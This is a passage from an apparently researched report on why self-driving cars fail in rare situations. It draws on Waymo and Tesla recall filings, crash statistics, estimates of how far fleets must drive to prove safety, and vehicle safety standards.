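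But the account leaves out how well the software judged the water's depth. Waymo describes the lane as only "potentially" impassable, and a flood differs from a puddle mainly in depth, which is hard to see. A camera records the water's surface and reflections, and smooth water can deflect a lidar pulse away from the car, so that no echo returns. If the software had labelled the water "flooded lane" but estimated its depth at 5 centimetres when it was 50, it would have made a perception error, and the filing's description would still be accurate.

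Waymo's first remedy in effect narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) so that its cars would meet fewer floods, and did not depend on detecting water better. According to a copy of NHTSA's summary, *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps. All 3,791 affected cars had these changes by 20 April, while Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy.

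This was not enough. About two weeks after filing the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). Weather limits can work only if someone predicts where the water will be, which is difficult because a street can flood within minutes.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's cars have entered closed freeway lanes repeatedly, and the problem returned after each of the company's first two fixes.

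| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handle closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo paused freeway service, then recalled 3,871 cars |
| June | Waymo updated the software from 16 June | Cars returned to freeways on 25 June |
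| November | Three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars on Interstate 280 | California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo filed two more recalls |

The April and May details come from the chronology in Waymo's recall filing, as quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The June dates come from a copy of NHTSA's summary, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

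Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June, attributes the incursions to software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is an error of decision and the second an error of perception. Waymo's wording allows for either or both to have caused any given incursion. An amended version that Waymo filed on 2 July keeps the same wording.

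In the chronology, Waymo gives a little more detail about Phoenix, writing that its cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. This could mean that the software missed the signs, misread them, or read them correctly without connecting them to the ramp the car was about to take, so the failure may not have been one of perception. Waymo repeats both causes for the Bay Area.

Coned-off lanes are difficult for a driving system because nothing solid blocks them. Cones on a fast road can stand many metres apart, so an occupancy map, which shows where something is without identifying what it is, would show plenty of room to drive between them. The closed lane may also be the emptiest part of the road. Sensors that measure shape can keep a car from hitting a wall, but a lane closure is a convention that the car has to recognise from the cones and signs.

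This also suggests how Waymo's two causes could work together. If a lorry ahead brakes suddenly, the planner will search for free space, and the closed lane is empty. If the software put the probability of a construction zone at only 60%, it might reasonably enter the lane to avoid a collision it rated as certain. Whether to call this a perception error or a wrong priority would then be partly a matter of choice.

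In an account from May, passenger Elliot Slade described construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said that his car sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The car may not have recognised the roadworks, or it may have recognised them and tried to get out quickly.

Seven incursions in a single day aren't independent pieces of evidence, because all the cars ran the same software and one unusual layout of cones could have caused the same error in each of them.

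Jacobs reports in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that Waymo planned to improve how its cars detect construction zones, recognize when they are already inside one, and behave once they know. It also planned new operating procedures. Changing both perception and decision-making is sensible when the cause is uncertain, but it means an outsider can't tell which change mattered or infer the cause from the remedy.

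The incursions continued after the improvements. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. CBS News reports that the DMV noted the latest incidents came after corrective actions for similar ones in May. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations.

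Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It suspended freeway service in its other markets too, the second such pause since it began driving passengers on freeways in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. It planned to continue freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

In the incident on Interstate 280, police cars were running a traffic break, holding back all the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. The Waymo car tried to pass them. The software could have labelled every police car correctly and still made this mistake if it treated them as slow vehicles to overtake.

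Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where people direct traffic by hand. Waymo said of the first that, in unusual circumstances, a car may inadvertently enter a closed lane and continue driving in it, according to *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents based on press reports. That description doesn't include a cause, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.

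### The school bus that the car had seen

Waymo's filing for its school bus recall does separate seeing from deciding. In December 2025, the company recalled about 3,000 cars because they had passed stopped school buses with flashing lights. Waymo attributed the fault to its rule about not holding up priority vehicles, which could make a car set off again after stopping for a bus. Since the car had already stopped, it had evidently detected a reason to stop, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would not have prevented the error.

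However, this explanation now looks incomplete. Austin's school district logged at least 24 more violations after the recall, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked.

If the filing was right about the cause, the new rule may have missed some situations. But there may also have been a second cause that the filing did not mention, such as a stop arm that the cameras detected too late. This is plausible because Vassilev and colleagues' detectors often missed a partly hidden stop sign until it was too late to stop. We can't tell from the number of violations whether there was a second cause, but it would help to know whether the cars in the later violations had stopped first, as in the filing, or had driven past without slowing.

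### What it would take to blame a classifier

To blame a classifier for an incident like these, an investigator has to show that its output was wrong at the time and that a correct output would have led to a safer manoeuvre. For the crash in Tempe, the NTSB published the software's labels and predictions for each moment before the impact, which showed that the output was wrong. Uber's simulation with improved software gave some evidence about whether a correct output would have helped, although the improved software differed in more than its labels.

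The filings on glare, smoke, floods and roadworks contain no such record. Manufacturers write their own recall filings, and the public explanation of the cause can be a single sentence. Waymo's sentence about floods implies that the car detected the water, and its account of the school buses implies that the car had seen them. If accurate and complete, both count against blaming a classifier. The "and/or" in the work-zone filing makes it unclear whether a classifier was at fault. For Tesla, NHTSA provides good evidence that FSD failed to detect vehicles and poor visibility, but failing to detect a vehicle is different from mislabelling it, and an attentive driver with an earlier warning might still have prevented some of the crashes.

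Public crash reports often contain even less. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a crash in New Jersey that killed a man. Tesla's data show that its driver assistance was engaged, but parts of the public record are redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the same problem for other deaths. Knowing that the system was engaged, meaning switched on, doesn't tell us what the cameras detected or whether the driver was steering at the critical moment.

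Not all these incidents should be counted as failures of image recognition, but the fact that no filing names a classifier doesn't rule them all out. A company can correctly describe a failure as a bad decision even when uncertain perception made that decision more likely, as in the example of the lorry and the closed lane.

The error counts that NHTSA requested from Tesla would be much better evidence, since they would show how often the visibility check fails and at what threshold. But Tesla may ask the agency to keep them confidential, in which case the public would get a redacted copy.

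## What rare unfamiliar inputs do to claims of reliability

Calling a whole car reliable means claiming that it will rarely cause harm over millions of miles, including in situations nobody has tested. This is a much larger claim than stating how often one of the car's checks fails. A classifier's accuracy on a benchmark is weak evidence for it, and even a long driving record leaves considerable uncertainty.

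### Why accuracy is not reliability

Suppose one classifier labels 99.9% of camera frames correctly and makes its errors at random. A second labels 99.99% correctly, but all its errors are on overturned buses, which it mislabels every time. The second is more dangerous, even though it makes a tenth as many errors. A car sees each object in many frames, so after a mistake the first classifier soon labels the object correctly. Its chance of making ten errors in a row is 1 in $10^{30}$, while the second classifier mislabels the bus in all ten frames. Most of the failures in earlier sections are like the second classifier's, because an object in a strange pose stays in that pose as the car approaches.

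Errors also repeat from car to car. Imagine a fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which gets stuck on one day in 1,000. If they get stuck independently, about one is stuck on a typical day, and the chance of more than five on the same day is about 0.06%. But if the cause affects every car at once, the fleet can run perfectly for 999 days and then stop completely on the next. The average is the same in both cases. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stalled hundreds of Waymo's cars and snarled traffic across the city, according to Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*

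Accuracy also counts every error equally, though some do far more harm than others. If error $i$ has probability $p_i$ and cost $c_i$, then

$$\text{expected harm}=\sum_i p_i\,c_i$$

A classifier can make a hundredth as many errors as another and still do 100 times as much harm. Suppose one classifier mistakes vans for trucks 1% of the time, and each mistake does 1 unit of harm. It does an average of 0.01 units of harm per object. If another overlooks pedestrians 0.01% of the time, and each miss does 10,000 units of harm, it averages 1 unit per object.

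### How far a fleet has to drive

One could ignore the classifier and count crashes instead. Suppose a fleet drives $N$ miles without a failure. If failures happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of such a clean record is

$$P(\text{no failures})=e^{-\lambda N}$$

The higher the rate, the luckier the fleet must have been. Statisticians usually rule out rates that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is the 95% upper bound:

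$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

After a million clean miles, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 3 failures per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher, it would have to drive

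$$N=\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. The national rate has changed a little since then. NHTSA's estimate for 2024 was about 1.2, which would reduce the distance to 250 million miles.

These figures assume no deaths. If one occurs, the bound rises to about $4.7/N$ and the distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% would require 96 deaths. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would record that many over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to bound the injury rate at that level.

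Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, used New York's taxis as an example. They drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes involving death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. By the same rule, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 400 million miles without such a crash to show that it is as safe. Koopman and Wagner call such distances optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that the test driving is representative and that failures are random and independent.

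Both assumptions are doubtful. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that software updates and changing surroundings can make them false. Strictly, every update resets the count of miles to zero, since no car has driven any miles with the new version. A company that keeps counting the earlier miles assumes that the update introduced no new fault. Cruise's crash into the articulated bus came from a fault that an update had introduced ten weeks earlier.

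The bound also gives little information about any one rare situation. In 275 million miles, a situation that arises once every million miles will come up about 275 times. If the fleet handles all of them, its failure rate in that situation is probably below about 1.1%. A situation that arises once every 100 million miles will come up only about three times, and even if the fleet handles all three, its failure rate in that situation could be over 60%.

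### Estimating how much is still new

If there were only a few such situations, this would matter little. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on breaking codes in the Second World War, devised a way to estimate how much remains unseen. If a log contains $n$ events, and $n_1$ types of event appear in it exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next event is of a new type})\approx\frac{n_1}{n}$$

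Suppose a company has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 800 of them are the only one of their type. About 8% of the next unusual events will then be of a type that isn't in the log. If we removed one event from the log at random and treated it as the next to happen, it would be new only if no other event in the log had the same type, which is the case for 800 of the 10,000.

The formula doesn't require anyone to know how many types exist. If a car meets an unusual event every 1,000 miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a week will log 1,000 of them, and about 80 will be of a new type. But the estimate applies only while the fleet keeps driving in similar places and weather. It also depends on how engineers sort the events. If they log deer, dogs and horses separately, they will have more types seen only once than if they log them all as "animal".

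A new type of event isn't necessarily dangerous. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that some rare cases are easy for a neural network even if its developers never saw them. The 8% is therefore an estimate of novelty, and engineers would need other evidence to estimate the risk.

### When fixing one failure at a time stops helping

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for years that testing can't eliminate some kinds of novelty. Koopman (2018) imagines two worlds in which a car encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In both, engineers drive a billion test miles and fix every surprise they find.

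| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Far longer, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

In the second world, the engineers fix about 1,000 faults and the car is hardly any safer. They could use the Good-Turing estimate to find out which world they were in. In the first, almost every kind of surprise would appear in the log several times. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 would appear only once, so the next surprise would have about a 99% chance of being a new kind.

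Researchers call a distribution like the second one heavy-tailed. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that driving cars and fixing the failures that occur may never make them acceptably safe, and that cars will also need a way to detect surprises. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the combination of how rare dangerous events are and how many ways driving scenes can vary.

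Koopman's numbers are invented, and the real distribution probably lies between his two scenarios. Some surprises are more common than others, so the first fixes should help a lot and later ones less and less.

Many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain both of these arrangements.

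He adds that engineers may fail to fix a problem even when they know about it, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects end-to-end training makes unwanted behavior harder to remove, though he calls this speculation. He thinks catching enough rare cases to make the risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

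His definition of an edge case weakens the argument a little. He counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, and infers that every mistake a car makes without an equipment defect must involve one. If so, no incident could count against his claim that edge cases are the central problem. The definition also fits badly with the school bus failures, which Waymo blamed on a rule rather than on training.

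### The developers' reply

Developers reply that they can fix unexpected failures in groups rather than one at a time. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes a tool called Meteor that searches its driving data for systematic weaknesses. Meteor generates hypotheses about what a set of failures has in common, retrieves more examples to test each one, and selects training examples for the whole group.

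Suppose the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's second world fall into 1,000 families of 100, and one fix works for a whole family. Each family would turn up about once every billion miles, so the test would reveal about 63% of them. After the fixes, the car would drive 2.7 million miles between surprises, compared with 1.01 million if each fix worked for only one kind.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far a fix generalises. The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Alcorn and colleagues found that training a classifier on objects in strange poses helped only with those objects, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed relatively few sketches and paintings to improve a model on those styles in general.

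Developers can also collect far more data than Koopman's test does. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so a company whose customers' cars recorded 1% of that driving would pass 100 billion miles in about three years. But the cars would have to detect which scenes were worth saving. Most of the recordings would also show how a person handled a scene, not whether the software would have handled it.

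Another option is to simulate rare scenes. If scene $s$ occurs $f_s$ times per mile and the car fails in it with probability $q_s$, then

$$\text{failures per mile}=\sum_s f_s\,q_s$$

A simulator can run the same scene thousands of times to estimate $q_s$ without waiting for it to happen on the road. The frequencies $f_s$ still have to come from real driving, and the sum omits every scene that nobody thought to simulate. The simulated road users also have to behave realistically. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that current models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they represent rare behaviour badly. The paper proposes a formula with one or two parameters that describes the rare behaviour of both human drivers and automated ones.

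Some developers hope to avoid the problem by building systems that understand traffic well enough to need fewer examples. One of them, Olson, says in a Tech Brew article (2026) that learning to drive by rote takes hundreds of millions of miles, while a system that can reason about how people behave needs much less data. Such a system would help most in Koopman's second world, but the tests of driving models described earlier found only a limited link between a model's written reasoning and the path it chose.

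### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the largest published record of driving with nobody at the wheel. It reports 271.3 million such miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the crash reductions it published.

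| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury in a crash between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
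| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even with only three serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. Front-to-rear crashes fell least and make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes, but the totals include cases where another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car.

Waymo's driving record can't yet show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The fleet has driven 271 million miles, almost as many as Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, but that calculation assumes no deaths and a system that doesn't change. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone.

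A peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* supports the comparison over a shorter distance, 56.7 million miles. Waymo summarises the results as 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82% fewer with injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo's researchers wrote the paper. Other people can repeat the calculations because the company publishes its mileage and the identifiers of the crash reports it files with NHTSA, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

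Insurance claims provide a partly separate check, because they don't depend on police reports. A study led by the reinsurance company Swiss Re covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than with human drivers, and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. These studies aren't fully independent either, because Swiss Re carried them out with Waymo, and two of the first study's six authors also worked on the 2025 paper.

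### Which humans and which roads

The usual objection to these comparisons is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. The second insurance study accounted for old cars by also comparing Waymo with drivers of vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's reductions were then 86% for property damage and 90% for injury, only slightly smaller than before. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

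Waymo also raises the human baseline for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles instead of 3.77. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

Location has a larger effect on the comparison with human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate is fairly similar in every city, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human baseline ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. As a result, Waymo's rate is 90% below the baseline in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Waymo adjusts the baseline for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

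The comparison also covers only surface streets in cities with little snow. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human baseline comes from the same kinds of road, so these limits don't make the comparison unfair, but the results may not apply elsewhere.

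Waymo also combines the miles driven by all its software versions, explaining that separating them would leave too few miles per version for a reliable result. The record is therefore good evidence of the fleet's past performance but weaker evidence about an update installed last week.

### Fewer crashes and stranger failures

A fleet can crash much less than human drivers and still fail in scenes that almost any person could handle. Human drivers cause most of their crashes in ordinary traffic. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes, distraction to 10% and fatigue to 2.5%. A computer has none of these problems, so it can be far safer in ordinary scenes, and ordinary scenes account for nearly all the miles. These hypothetical rates show what that does to the average:

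| | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Automated crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 99.99% | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Unusual scenes | 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 |
| All scenes | 100% | 3.8 | 0.6 |

The automated fleet is 100 times as likely as a person to crash in an unusual scene, but it has 84% fewer crashes overall. If it expanded to places where unusual scenes made up 0.3% of the miles, its crash rate would rise to 3.5 and it would lose most of its advantage.

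Many failures also never appear in crash figures. A car that blocks a fire engine may delay a rescue without hitting anything. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody definitively showed that any of them harmed a person, but each took up firefighters' time or attention in an emergency.

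Weighing these failures against the lower crash rate is partly an ethical question. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an argument that compares a self-driving company to a drug company, which can't excuse a death in a trial by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway. The opposing argument is that if the cars really do crash less, delaying them leads to more deaths. Schneier finds both arguments compelling. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* treats a reduction in total harm as only the starting point.

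In the US, NHTSA can act against a specific defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and according to Koopman and Widen, it has not historically excused such a defect because the vehicle was safe overall. A company can therefore have a much better crash record than human drivers and still have to recall its cars.

### How safety standards treat unknown hazards

Two engineering standards address hazards that a crash record doesn't show. The older one, ISO 26262, covers vehicles that malfunction. But a classifier that labels an overturned bus a snowplow may be running exactly as its developers built it. ISO 21448 covers this case. It defines the "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies.

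Koopman and Widen describe two forms of functional insufficiency. One is a gap in the specification, such as Uber's failure to include people who cross away from crosswalks. The other is a technical limit, such as a lidar whose beams pass on either side of a chain. Either can cause dangerous behaviour under particular circumstances, called triggering conditions.

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers use testing and analysis to find unknown hazardous scenarios, then fix or avoid them, and repeat this until the remaining risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen observe that this method assumes engineers can make the specification complete enough before the cars go into service. In Koopman's second world they can't, because a billion test miles would leave 99% of the hazardous scenarios unknown. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns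 in Automated Driving Perception* raises the same difficulty for neural networks, because ISO 21448 requires developers to determine the risk from rare cases, but the test data may contain few or none.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment. It strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. If engineers checked 1,000 hazards separately and found that each would cause a crash only once in a billion miles, they might accept every one, but together the hazards would cause a crash every million miles. UL 4600 also counts damage to property and the environment as losses, and lists many unusual conditions for engineers to consider. However, it leaves whoever writes the safety case considerable freedom to define "safe".

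ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the other two ISO standards to problems that arise from machine learning in a vehicle's AI components, including training data that don't represent the conditions of use. It covers how developers collect and check data, test the trained model and monitor it after release. These steps can't directly reveal an unknown scenario, but they give an assessor a reason to ask which conditions the training data leave out.

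The most direct way to reduce the unfamiliar situations a car encounters is to limit where and when it drives, through its operational design domain (ODD). A fleet that stays off freeways will never encounter a closed freeway lane. A limit works only for conditions that engineers can name and the car can detect, so it can exclude snow but not a sofa in the road. Koopman and Widen argue that an autonomous vehicle has to enforce these limits itself because it has no driver. It should not start a trip outside them, and it should respond safely if a sudden change, such as a flood, puts it outside them on the way. Each time a company widens the limits, its cars encounter situations that their earlier miles didn't cover.

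When a car meets something unexpected despite these limits, companies rely on remote assistants. Koopman thinks robotaxis aren't viable for general use without them. But even when a car detects that it needs help, the assistant has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve it, and avoid making a mistake. A power cut makes this harder, because hundreds of cars may request help at once.

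### A letter about emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars that the agency had documented multiple cases in which cars drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called the inability to detect and respond to such situations a "functional insufficiency", the term used in ISO 21448, and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

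This matters because a company can more easily excuse a failure that nobody could have foreseen. If emergency scenes are ordinary, they are known hazards, and the company can't use the heavy-tail argument to excuse failing in them. Transport Topics (2026) similarly describes the recent incidents as struggles with situations that human drivers commonly encounter. The size of a fleet strengthens Morrison's point. If a car passes an emergency scene once every 5,000 miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will pass 800 in that time.

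Koopman would still call emergency scenes edge cases if the training data contained too few of them. He and Morrison use the term differently, but they agree that calling a scene an edge case doesn't excuse a company from handling it. Emergency scenes also vary a great deal, so a car may handle most of them and fail at one where smoke hides the traffic cones.

The letter tells developers to make the problem a priority and announces meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It doesn't order a recall or set a standard that cars have to meet. NHTSA's accompanying press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, says the agency has begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles, and by law those standards have to be objective. An objective test needs scenes the agency can describe and repeat, so a developer could train a car to pass them without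 making it reliable at a fire scene with a different layout.
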